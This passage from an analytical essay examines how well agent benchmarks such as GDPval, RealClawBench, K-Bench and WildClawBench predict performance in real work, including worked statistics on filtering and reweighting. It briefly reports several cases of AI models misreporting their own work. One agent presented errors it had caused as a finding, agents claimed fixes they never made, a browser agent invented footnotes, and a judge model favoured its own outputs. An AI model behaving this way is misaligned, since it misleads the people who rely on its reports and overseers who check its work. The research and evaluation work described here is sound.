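Patwardhan and colleagues tested one of these factors separately by giving models GDPval tasks with less context, and performance fell. They acknowledge that people in real jobs often have to put effort into finding out the full context and what to work on, and the standard version of GDPval removes that effort. Agents also did worse in the experiments on rewritten bug reports when the request left out information.

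AA-Briefcase, a benchmark from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, consists of projects that would take weeks and whose context, as in many offices, is scattered over thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. The projects are difficult in other ways too, so unlike Hua and Lian's experiment, the 3% result doesn't isolate the effect of scattered context.

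Missing context also changes whether it's worth letting an agent try a task first. Patwardhan and colleagues found that professionals could save time and money by letting the model try, reviewing the result, and doing the task by hand if no attempt was good enough.

A simple version with one attempt shows what the saving depends on. Let H be the hours the professional would need to do the task alone, R the hours needed to review the agent's work, C the hours needed to write down the context, and p the chance that the work is acceptable. Trying the agent first saves time on average if

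$$C + R + (1-p)H < H, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad p > \frac{C+R}{H}$$

For a seven-hour task with a one-hour review and the context already written, p has to be above 1/7, or about 14%. If the professional first has to spend two hours gathering and explaining the context, p has to be above 3/7, or about 43%. Explaining less would reduce C, but it would also reduce p. GDPval's requests come with the context already written, so its scores apply better to companies that already have good briefs than to companies that would have to write them.

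The formula assumes that a failed attempt is worthless and that the reviewer catches every serious fault. If a failed attempt can still be used as a first draft, the agent is more useful than the formula suggests. It is less useful if the reviewer misses serious faults in work that looks convincing.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

An employer can avoid much of the sampling problem by testing agents on its own work. Ho did this in February 2026 with three tasks from Epoch AI, most of them from his own job. He picked them to be fairly hard for the models of the time.

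- Claude Code rebuilt an interactive website for an economic model. The site ran, but many of its predictions were far from the original's.
- Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a newsletter article from supplied data. After two rounds of feedback with about 40 comments, Ho still thought it would be easier to start again.
- ChatGPT Atlas, a browser agent, copied an article from Google Docs to a newsletter site. It transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

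Epoch AI then turned the idea into a regular evaluation. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks based on the organization's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no help from people.

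The score is the share of an employee's grading criteria that the output met, and 100% means Epoch AI would be happy to automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the work, because they may have met the easier criteria. Staff would have rejected or revised every output if a colleague had submitted it.

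In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. Then it reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A report like this could meet most of the criteria for a pilot experiment, but its main conclusion would be wrong.

Hong and colleagues also removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. Leaving the task out lowers the average only slightly, since adding a task with a score of 100% to 11 tasks that average 65% would raise the average to about 68%.

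*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models. Evaluators again graded the work by hand against the standard for employees, and no model met it on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analyzing a data center, so whether an agent is good enough depends partly on whom it is supposed to replace.

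On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a serious problem for any setup in which an agent checks its own work, although a separate critic with different instructions might do better.

The 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is striking because the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record on the index with a score of 174. Two models can reach the same score with different strengths, and the index gives most weight to abilities that benchmarks can easily grade. Epoch AI's own tasks depend more on judgment and presentation.

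There was already a hint of such a difference between the two companies' models at GDPval's launch. Graders found that Claude Opus 4.1 was best at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was best at following instructions and calculating correctly. But Claude models aren't better at all real work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on the professional tasks that Kan and colleagues chose, ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The model may meet those standards in some industries, but it didn't meet Epoch AI's.

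The size of the 17-point gap is also uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A measured gap of 17 points would then be compatible with a true gap of about 2 to 32 points on work of this kind.

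All the tasks also come from one employer, a research organization with particular views on what makes a good chart or an interesting finding. Its staff are more likely than a general evaluator to notice a misleading experiment in their own field. But they may also mark an agent down for work that doesn't suit the organization's taste, even if another employer might accept it.

As in METR's study, the agents got one attempt and no help, which is stricter than the conditions staff work under. Ho says his own articles usually benefit from colleagues' comments, and an employee's first draft might not score 100% either. Feedback doesn't always fix an agent's work, though. Ho's 40 comments fixed some of the article's problems and introduced others.

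## Benchmarks drawn from real agent sessions

Epoch AI could test agents on its own staff's work because it knows what that work involves. Companies that run agents for many users instead have logs of what people asked for and what the agent did. If benchmark builders draw tasks from these logs, the mix of requests comes from users rather than from an expert's idea of a typical job.

A logged request can't go straight into a benchmark. Its files may have changed or contain private data, its wording may depend on an earlier conversation, and the log usually doesn't show what would have counted as success. RealClawBench rebuilds each task so that a program can grade it. K-Bench leaves requests as users wrote them and uses language models to judge the results.

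### Rebuilding developers' sessions

*RealClawBench* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from OpenClaw, an open-source harness in which people ask an agent to edit files, run commands and build small projects. The users were all employees of one organization doing their ordinary work. The logs contained 450,766 model calls, which the researchers grouped into 110,170 sessions.

| Stage | Number left | What dropped out |
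|---|---|---|
| Sessions with tools | 76,155 | Sessions in which the agent had no tools |
| Cleaned sessions | 40,713 | Automatic messages, such as scheduled jobs and system templates |
| High-quality sessions | 6,995 | Requests without a clear purpose, duplicates, greetings, follow-ups to earlier work, anything containing secrets |
| Scorable sessions | 5,260 | Failed or unclear sessions with no final state that a program could check |
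| Draft tasks | 414 | Sessions that the researchers didn't turn into tasks |
| Final tasks | 281 | Ambiguous, unstable or unreproducible drafts |

Removing scheduled jobs and duplicates does little harm. But the quality filter, which cut the cleaned sessions by 83%, also removed unclear requests, much as OpenAI's filter did for SWE-bench. The next filter removed sessions that had failed without leaving anything to check. If the original agent failed because the work was hard, the remaining tasks are easier than the ones people sent. The drop from 5,260 to 414 was probably due mostly to how many tasks the team wanted to build.

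For each task, Lv and colleagues rebuilt the workspace from evidence in the log, including the files, the software and the expected location of the output. When a task relied on a private service, they substituted prepared data or rejected the task. They then rewrote the request so that it made sense without the earlier conversation, taking care not to add hints about the solution. Finally, they wrote a verifier, which might check that a file exists and has the right structure. They excluded tasks that called for subjective or aesthetic judgment.

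The finished set still includes tasks that a panel of experts might never have thought of. Eighteen of the 281 involve building a game on a single web page, slightly more than involve fixing a bug that stops a program from compiling or running.

To check that the filters hadn't distorted the mix, Lv and colleagues compared the final tasks with the 76,155 sessions on four features: the type of task, the number of user messages, the number of tools available and the number of tool calls. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If p_k is the share of category k in the benchmark, q_k its share in the logs and m_k the average of the two, the divergence is

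$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k p_k\log_2\frac{p_k}{m_k}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k q_k\log_2\frac{q_k}{m_k}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no category in common. The largest value was 0.0448, for the number of tools. A shift from an even split between two categories to 74% and 26% would produce about the same value. For task type, the divergence was 0.0294, comparable to a shift from an even split to 70% and 30%.

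The answer also depends on how the tasks are sorted. In a separate comparison with other benchmarks, Lv and colleagues used a different measure, total variation distance, and got 0.271, which means that about 27% of RealClawBench's tasks would have to change category to match the logs. Part of the mismatch is deliberate, because the researchers reserved a minimum number of places for rare types of task.

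None of these comparisons measures how clearly users wrote. Lv and colleagues ran eight automatic checks on the wording of each benchmark's tasks, such as whether an instruction names a file or gives a format. RealClawBench's instructions passed an average of 6.37 checks, compared with 3.85 for SWE-bench, which the researchers count as a sign of realism. But they ran the checks on the rewritten instructions. Kim and colleagues found that real opening messages are usually much sparser, so some of the explicitness may come from the rewriting.

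Fourteen models each attempted every task three times, with a ten-minute limit per attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average pass rate (65.8%), just ahead of GPT-5.5 (65.0%), and GPT-OSS 120B had the lowest (42.7%). Opus solved 75.1% of the tasks in at least one of its three attempts, so a user who retried failed tasks would have done somewhat better.

The researchers then applied the same procedure to a later set of logs and got 34 new tasks. The 14 models averaged 57.2% on these and 56.0% on the original 281, which is reassuring about the method. Individual models' scores changed more. GPT-5.5 came first with 71.6% and Opus 4.7 fell to 61.8%, but with only 34 tasks, such changes could easily be due to chance.

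### How reliable the verifiers are

RealClawBench's verifiers can fail largely correct work over a detail. In one task, the agent has to stop an error message from revealing users' access tokens by passing the message through an existing cleaning function. Of 44 runs, 26 failed. In some of these, the agent deleted important login functions and then reported that it had fixed the leak. In others, the agent made the change but didn't print a confirmation that the task required.

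Lv and colleagues also tested language models as auditors by comparing their verdicts with human labels on all 281 tasks. An auditor that saw only the task, the grading criteria and the agent's final output agreed with people 31.7% of the time. When the auditor also saw records of the agent's actions and the verifier's checks, agreement rose to 81.5%. An agent can describe edits it never made, and an auditor can't detect this from the final message alone. The experiment is good evidence for giving a judge access to the work itself, but it doesn't measure how often people agree with the verifiers, which produce the benchmark's scores.

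### Sending requests as scientists wrote them

In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) used real scientific requests without rebuilding them. The requests came from K-Dense Web, an agent application for scientists that had logged about 18,000 sessions. They drew 200 sessions at random and took the user's first message word for word, with any attached files. They then dropped 22 sessions because at least one of the nine models had refused the request on safety grounds. The remaining 178 requests produced 1,602 runs, one per model for each request.

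This sample includes attached files and long requests, which a tidier benchmark would probably leave out. About 70% of the requests came with at least one file. Judges considered 35.6% of the runs on those requests fully successful, compared with 50.7% of the runs on requests without files. Attachments barely affected the strongest models' scores but lowered the weaker models' scores by 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, so a benchmark without files would make weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. All nine models also did worse on the longest quarter of requests than on the shortest quarter.

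Because there were no reference answers, three language models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.8 Max) graded the runs. Each judge could open the files an agent had produced. It scored the run from 0 to 10, where 8 means a scientist in the field would accept the work with minor edits, and judged whether the user would be satisfied without any follow-up.

| Judge | Average score | Runs judged fully successful | Models averaging 8 or more |
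|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.37 | 22.2% | 0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.24 | 42.2% | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 6.38 | 48.9% | 2 |

The judges rated 40.1% of runs fully successful by majority vote. They agreed well on which models were better. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.955. But they disagreed about what counts as good enough and split two to one on 35% of the runs.

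The top of the ranking is less certain, because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models being ranked. It had the highest average, 8.04, ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 7.62, but the other two judges both put Opus first. Brueckner and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol favored its own runs by about 0.83 points, roughly twice its lead over Opus. It rated them about 2.85 points above the other models' runs, while the other judges put the difference at about 2.02.

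No person scored any of the K-Bench runs, and unlike GDPval, the benchmark has no professional's work to compare them with. The judges could therefore all be too strict, or too lenient like the Remote Labor Index's automated judge, even if their rankings are sound.

The requests are also private, so outsiders can't run a new model on them or check the grading for mistakes. All four authors disclose that they work for K-Dense. The product's own harness wasn't tested, so the company had no entry to favor.

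### Lost tasks or uncertain grades

Brueckner and colleagues describe K-Bench's design as the opposite trade-off to RealClawBench's. RealClawBench has a fixed standard for success, but only 5,260 of its 40,713 cleaned developer sessions (13%) were clear, safe and checkable enough to score. K-Bench kept 89% of the sessions it drew, but its success rate could be 22% or 49% depending on the judge.

*LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) loses realism at a different point, when annotators rewrite users' questions to suit the grading method. It started with questions that people had posted on public sites such as Quora, Zhihu and Stack Overflow, and kept 1,112 that required a tool and that a simple search couldn't answer. Since most were open-ended, annotators changed them into questions with one short, fixed answer, and made up tasks for categories that had none. The best product solved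 35.3% of the resulting 374 tasks, compared with 69.3% for people. The set is probably also harder than everyday requests, because people tend to post questions in public when they couldn't find the answer themselves.

### Simulated users in place of real ones

Both log-based benchmarks also lose most of the conversation. K-Bench drops everything after the first message, and RealClawBench condenses a session into one instruction. The user's recorded replies are of little use in a new test, because the agent may ask different questions. Benchmarks that need a conversation therefore usually have a language model play the user, as in several experiments on vague requests and clarifying questions.

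*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated customers with people on τ-bench, a benchmark of airline and retail customer service. In τ-bench, a simulated customer is given a goal, such as booking a one-way flight, and talks to the agent. A program then checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customer in the same 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

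The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played the customer, with a success rate of up to 77.8%, about 14 points higher.

The simulated customers were easier to deal with than real ones. They tended to give all the details at once, whereas people often left some out. GPT-4o's messages were polite 49% of the time, compared with 15% for people, and short only 1% of the time, compared with 29%. Real customers also complained when something went wrong, while simulated ones often tried another approach.

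When four models that other researchers had trained to imitate people played the user, agents succeeded less often than they did with real people. Zhou and colleagues think this was because the models were bad at following the instructions for their role, not because they were more realistic. In a small trial with GPT-5 mini, asking the simulator to behave more like the people in the study made some of its habits more human, but moved the success rates further from those with people.

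The participants were playing a role too, and someone with a real canceled flight might be less patient or more careful about details. The participants also disagreed with τ-bench's grading program. They considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and 33% of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partly successful. The program may still have been right, because a customer may be happy with a refund that the airline's policy forbids.

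The bias may not go the same way on every task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study of 18 retail tasks, found that an agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US participants on tasks where it had never succeeded with a simulated user. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, its success rate with people was 39.0%. Chance in the sorting probably explains some of this, because the researchers grouped the tasks by their results in only five simulated runs.

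Seshadri and colleagues also ran the same agent on all 115 retail tasks with four different simulators, and its success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. If developers tested two agents with different simulators, a difference of that size could come from the simulators alone but look like real progress.

### Realistic tasks chosen to separate models

A benchmark can also be described as realistic when none of its tasks come from real use. *WildClawBench* (Ding, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 tasks for "real-world, long-horizon" evaluation, all written by eight researchers in two weeks. In one, the agent turns a 45-minute football video into a match report with clips of the goals. The working conditions are realistic, because agents run in harnesses that people use, with a real browser, file system and command line.

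The team ran several models on each candidate task and kept the task only if two models' scores differed by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reviewers then redesigned tasks that were hard because of ambiguity or poor grading. The 19 models run in the OpenClaw harness scored between 19.3% and 62.2%. Switching harnesses changed one model's score by as much as 18 points.

A filter like this suits a leaderboard, but it removes the information needed to estimate success in use. Suppose that in real use, a share e of tasks are so easy that every model solves them, a share d separate the models, and no model can do the rest. If a model solves a share s of the separating tasks, its success rate in use is

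$$e + d\,s$$

The benchmark contains only the separating tasks, so its score is s. Two hypothetical offices use the same model, which scores 50% on the benchmark.

| | Every model succeeds | Models differ | No model succeeds | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | 60% | 30% | 10% | 75% |
| Office B | 10% | 30% | 60% | 25% |

The benchmark score is the same for both offices, so it can't be used to predict whether success in use will be higher or lower. The gap between models also changes in use. If another model scores 30% on the benchmark, it trails by 20 points there but by only 6 in either office, because the two models perform differently on only 30% of the work.

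Eight models have scores from both WildClawBench and RealClawBench in the same harness. Their scores span 28 points on WildClawBench, which is filtered, and 14 on RealClawBench, which is drawn from logs. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same on both (62.2% and 65.8%), but MiniMax M2.7 scored 33.8% on WildClawBench and 53.7% on RealClawBench. The filter is only one possible reason for the difference, since WildClawBench also has many tasks with images or video, on which most of these models scored lower.

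K-Bench, whose tasks come from real requests, gives an idea of how much filtering out tasks that don't separate models might change the results. All nine models succeeded on six of its 178 tasks, and none succeeded on 22. Removing those 28 would raise the overall success rate only from 40.1% to 43.6%. Readers can calculate this effect only because Brueckner and colleagues kept those tasks in the benchmark.

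The mix of written tasks also differs from what people asked for. About 37% of WildClawBench's tasks and 80% of SWE-bench's would have to change category to match the OpenClaw logs, compared with 27% of RealClawBench's. This comparison favors RealClawBench because its tasks came from those logs. Against the later logs, which contributed none of its tasks, RealClawBench's figure was 26% and WildClawBench's was 43%. Employees elsewhere might use the same software quite differently.

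### People choose which work to give an agent

Even a perfect sample of the logs would leave out the work that people never gave to an agent. An employee who has seen an agent ruin two presentations will probably make the third by hand, and the logs will not include it. Logs therefore overrepresent work that users expect to go well. This is fine for predicting how an agent will do on the requests it gets now, but it makes the agent look too good to an employer who plans to give it the whole job.

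METR's trial of developer productivity, which also supplied the tasks for its first study of mergeable patches, shows how strong such preferences can become. In the original trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers listed real work they wanted to do on their own projects. The researchers then decided at random whether the developer could use AI tools for each of 246 tasks.

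Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. They used early-2025 tools, mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the tasks on the list, but developers choose which tasks to list. One participant says in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they held back work that seemed too important or daunting to risk having to do without AI. They also left out large, open-ended projects, where they thought AI might have helped more.

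By the follow-up, which started in August 2025, this had become a serious problem. METR (2026) reported that 30–50% of the developers were withholding some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

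Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect, but withholding tasks probably made both estimates understate the benefit of AI.

If developers withhold the tasks on which AI saves the most time, the trial understates the average saving across all their tasks. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take the same time by hand, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 50% on the other 30. The average saving is 18.5%. If the developer withholds half of the 30, the average saving on the submitted tasks is 12.9%. If the developer withholds all 30, it is 5%. Even with perfect random assignment, the trial measures the effect only on the submitted tasks.

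Some developers also dropped tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. If they dropped the slowest ones, the remaining work without AI would look too fast, which would again hide some of AI's benefit. Developers who ran agents in the background while doing something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers more than the estimates suggest, but that the data are only very weak evidence of how much.

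Developers keep some tasks out of METR's trial because they want to use AI on them, which makes AI look less useful. The same tasks are common in logs of agent sessions, which makes agents look more capable across the whole job than they are. METR has considered assigning fixed tasks so that developers can't withhold work, but researchers would then be choosing the tasks again.

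## Ways to measure and correct the gap

Most comparisons between a benchmark and real use change several things at once, so they can't show how much of the gap comes from the filter. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019), an older study of image recognition, came much closer to showing this. It used three versions of a test, built from one pool of photographs, and varied only how strongly people had to agree on each photograph's label.

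### One pool of photographs, three filters

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs that researchers used for about a decade to compare image classifiers, programs that name the main object in a picture. Its creators gathered candidate photographs from the web and had online workers pick out the correctly labeled ones. Recht and colleagues repeated this process with new photographs from Flickr. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected the ones that showed a given object. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

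Each of the three new test sets has 10,000 pictures, ten for every type of object. Recht and colleagues removed wrongly labeled pictures from all three by hand.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
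| Ten highest selection frequencies for each object | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The pictures all came from the same source and had correct labels, yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between the loosest and strictest rules. That is about the difference between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the early network AlexNet and a few built to match it.

The models' ranking hardly changed. On the matched set, the original leader fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and from first place to third, while AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0% and stayed in 64th. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might happen. Suppose the difficulty of the pictures is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a classifier has skill s. Its accuracy is then

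$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a looser filter raises μ and leaves σ alone, the number in the brackets drops by the same amount for every classifier, so their order stays the same. The published scores fit this well. The number drops by 0.36 for the original leader, 0.31 for AlexNet and 0.32 for a much weaker method that doesn't use a neural network.

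If agents behaved this way, a benchmark's maintainers could rerun a few of them under a looser filter and predict the others' scores. But this requires one scale of difficulty for all models, and the SWE-bench maintainers' different verdicts on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest there may not be one.

### How noisy ratings distort a matched sample

The drop of nearly 12 points on the matched set was puzzling because its pictures were supposed to be as clear as the originals. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the selection frequencies.

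They use two piles of coins to explain the problem. The coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand, as a match for the rigged ones. The two groups now have identical records, but on the next ten flips the fair coins will land heads only about half the time.

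The Flickr pool probably contained many more unclear pictures than the original test, which had already been filtered. A Flickr picture that eight of ten workers selected was therefore more likely to have reached that score by luck than an original picture with the same score. When Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge each picture, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original test and 80.7% for the matched one. Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%, so the matched set went from two points ahead to 4.5 points behind.

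A small model shows how the number of workers matters. Engstrom and colleagues describe the true selection frequencies with beta distributions, a standard family for proportions: Beta(α + 1, β) for the original test and Beta(α, β) for the Flickr pool. After matching on the votes of n workers, the new set has the distribution

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha+1,\beta)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta)$$

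With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 29% of the matched set still looks like the unfiltered pool. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%.

After correcting for the noise, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point drop they measured remained unexplained. So a careful attempt to reproduce a filter can itself create a gap. The same could happen when researchers use a language model's clarity ratings to match benchmark tasks to real requests. They should rate the chosen tasks again, because the error won't show up in the ratings used to select them. Features that a program can count exactly, such as the number of tools in a session, don't have this problem.

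### Removing one advantage at a time

Agents in a benchmark often have several advantages, such as clear requests, good guidance and suitable tools. The most direct way to measure how much these help is to keep the tasks the same and remove the advantages in steps. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* did this for skills. The agent first had to select its guidance, then search for it, and finally adapt it.

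This method assumes that the final condition resembles ordinary use. That experiment made the guidance realistic but kept SkillsBench's carefully written instructions, so the result leaves out any drop in performance caused by vague requests.

The size of each step can also depend on the order. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gives a real example, although it concerns a change of tasks and software and not a loss of advantages. METR had revised its set of tasks and moved to different evaluation software at about the same time. To separate the effects, it ran three models in all four combinations. These are the time horizons for OpenAI's o3, in minutes:

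| | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 94 | 116 |
| New software | 78 | 119 |

If METR had changed the software first, it would have seen a loss of 16 minutes from the software and a gain of 41 from the tasks. In the other order, the tasks add 22 minutes and the software adds 3. The total gain is 25 minutes either way. The four estimates are very uncertain (the first has an interval from 49 to 171 minutes), so the interaction between software and tasks may be partly noise, but a researcher who tried only one order wouldn't have seen it.

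Averaging the two orders gives −6.5 minutes for the software and +31.5 for the tasks, much as Kitagawa averaged the weights in her formula. The number of combinations to test doubles with each added advantage, from eight for three advantages to 1,024 for ten. A reasonable compromise is to test every combination of the two or three advantages that seem most important and change the rest together.

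### Scoring the rejected tasks

Rerunning the accepted tasks under worse conditions can't show what the filter removed. For that, researchers need to run agents on some of the rejected tasks, preferably a random sample. If a is the share of candidates that reviewers accepted, the average lift across all the candidates is

$$a\,L_{\text{accepted}}+(1-a)\,L_{\text{rejected}}$$

Li and colleagues accepted 87 of 400 submissions for version 1.1 of SkillsBench and measured a lift of 16.6 points on them. If skills added 5 points on the rejected tasks, the average lift over all submissions would be 7.5 points. If they added 10, it would be 11.4. Testing a sample of 50 rejected tasks might be enough to tell whether the filter changes the average a lot. If the lift has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average over that sample would have a standard error of 25/√50, or about 3.5 points.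 Since rejected tasks are 78% of submissions, this would add about 2.8 points of uncertainty to the overall average.

Some of the necessary data may already exist. SkillsBench's review process calls for a report on each task that includes a verdict, which can be a rejection, and agents' pass rates with and without skills. Publishing those reports would help, but fresh runs would be better because reviewers used the same results to select tasks.

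The method also assumes that someone can score the rejected tasks fairly, but tasks are often rejected because no one can. A task with a broken reference solution can't measure the agent's ability. Li and colleagues also reject tasks with invented data or instructions written by a language model, and it isn't obvious that leaving these out makes a benchmark less like real use. Leaving out vague requests does, because people send them. Evaluators therefore need to sort the sample by reason for rejection and have people grade the outputs where no fair test exists. My rough estimate that GPT-4o solved 8% of the tasks OpenAI removed from SWE-bench mixes vague requests with broken tasks, so it's a poor guide to how the model handles vague requests.

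Tasks that nobody submitted remain out of reach, however large the sample.

### Rating tasks for messiness

Researchers can also check whether agents do worse on the benchmark tasks that are more like real work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR did this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the paper that introduced time horizons. They listed 16 features that tend to make real work harder than a test, such as a limited resource that the agent can use up or a need to coordinate with others in real time. A task's messiness score is the number of these features it has.

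Messy tasks may also be longer, so Kwa and colleagues compared each task's success rate with the rate expected from its length alone. Each additional messiness feature was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. Agents had improved at a similar pace on the messier and cleaner tasks, which is some evidence that progress wasn't confined to tidy problems.

Using the relationship to predict success in real use is much harder. No task had more than 8 of the 16 features, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would have at least 9. If an agent succeeds on 60% of tasks with three features, a straight line that falls 8 points per feature predicts an impossible −4% on tasks with eleven. A cumulative normal curve with the same slope at the starting point predicts 8%, which is possible, but no task in the set has enough features to test that prediction.

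Noise in the ratings causes another error. If raters sometimes miss a feature or see one that isn't there, tasks with different scores are more alike than they look, and the measured effect shrinks. If random errors account for a quarter of the variance in the scores, a true loss of 8 points per feature would appear as 6.

Quality control can also remove the tasks that would be most informative. For its new set, METR dropped 15 tasks and changed 53, generally because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. These changes make sense when the aim is to measure ability, but they leave fewer tasks for studying how much confusing instructions hurt performance. The correction for length is also weaker for long tasks, because METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

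### Reweighting to the mix of real use

When the main problem is the mix of tasks, researchers can weight the benchmark's result for each type of task by that type's share of real use. This corrects only for the mix, so researchers must assume that agents do as well on each type of task in real use as they do in the benchmark.

SkillsBench's February version is a good worked example because its software lift was so low and software is so common among public skills. Li and colleagues classified 53% of public skills as software and infrastructure, 22% as data analysis, 12% as writing and 13% as other. The benchmark uses different categories, so each of these has to be matched to an approximate equivalent.

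| Public skills | Share | Stand-in from SkillsBench | Lift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software and infrastructure | 53% | Software engineering | 4.5 |
| Data analysis | 22% | Software engineering, finance or office work | 4.5, 15.1 or 17.8 |
| Writing | 12% | Office work | 17.8 |
| Other | 13% | Average of all tasks | 16.2 |

Without data analysis, the weighted sum is 0.53 × 4.5 + 0.12 × 17.8 + 0.13 × 16.2 = 6.6 points. Data analysis adds between 1.0 and 3.9, depending on the stand-in. The reweighted lift is therefore 7.6 to 10.5 points, compared with 16.2 in the benchmark.

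The mapping is rough, since writing a blog post isn't much like filling in a court form, which is one of the office tasks. Version 1.1 gives quite a different answer. Its survey of public skills has new categories, and four of them (tools, development, testing and security, and infrastructure) add up to 54.3%, close to the earlier share. Matching those four to software, business and documentation to office work, and media to media gives an average lift of 12.9 to 14.5 points, depending on whether software or natural science stands in for data skills. The benchmark's own figure was 16.6. Most of the difference from the earlier estimate comes from the software lift, which rose from 4.5 points to 11.6 when the tasks and models changed.

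**Shares of published skills** can also differ from shares of use. *Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of public skills for Claude, found that software engineering made up 54.7% of listings. But by average installs per skill, a rough measure of demand, software was oversupplied, while content creation and information retrieval were undersupplied. Moving 12 points of weight from software to writing in the February example would raise the average by 1.6 points.

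Even the published shares vary by marketplace. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) examined software-related skills on four marketplaces and analyzed each one separately because their categories differ. "Development" dominated SkillNet, while SkillsMP had a more even spread across tools, testing, development and infrastructure. A third marketplace changed its categories during the study.

**The number of tasks per type** limits the precision of any such estimate. The February paper lists 16 evaluated software tasks. On one of them, merging product categories from several companies, skills lowered the pass rate by 39.3 points. Without that task, the software lift would have been about 7.4 points instead of 4.5, and the reweighted range would have been 9.8 to 12.1.

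If lifts within type k have standard deviation σ_k and the benchmark has n_k tasks of that type, the standard error of an average with weights u_k is

$$\sqrt{\sum_k u_k^2\,\frac{\sigma_k^2}{n_k}}$$

Suppose again that the standard deviation is 25 points for every task type. The plain average over 84 tasks has a standard error of 2.7 points. When software tasks stand in for data analysis as well, 16 tasks carry 75% of the weight and the standard error rises to about 4.8 points. The lowest estimate, 7.6 points, has a 95% interval from about −2 to 17, which still includes the original 16.2. Reweighting probably moved the estimate in the right direction but also made it much less certain.

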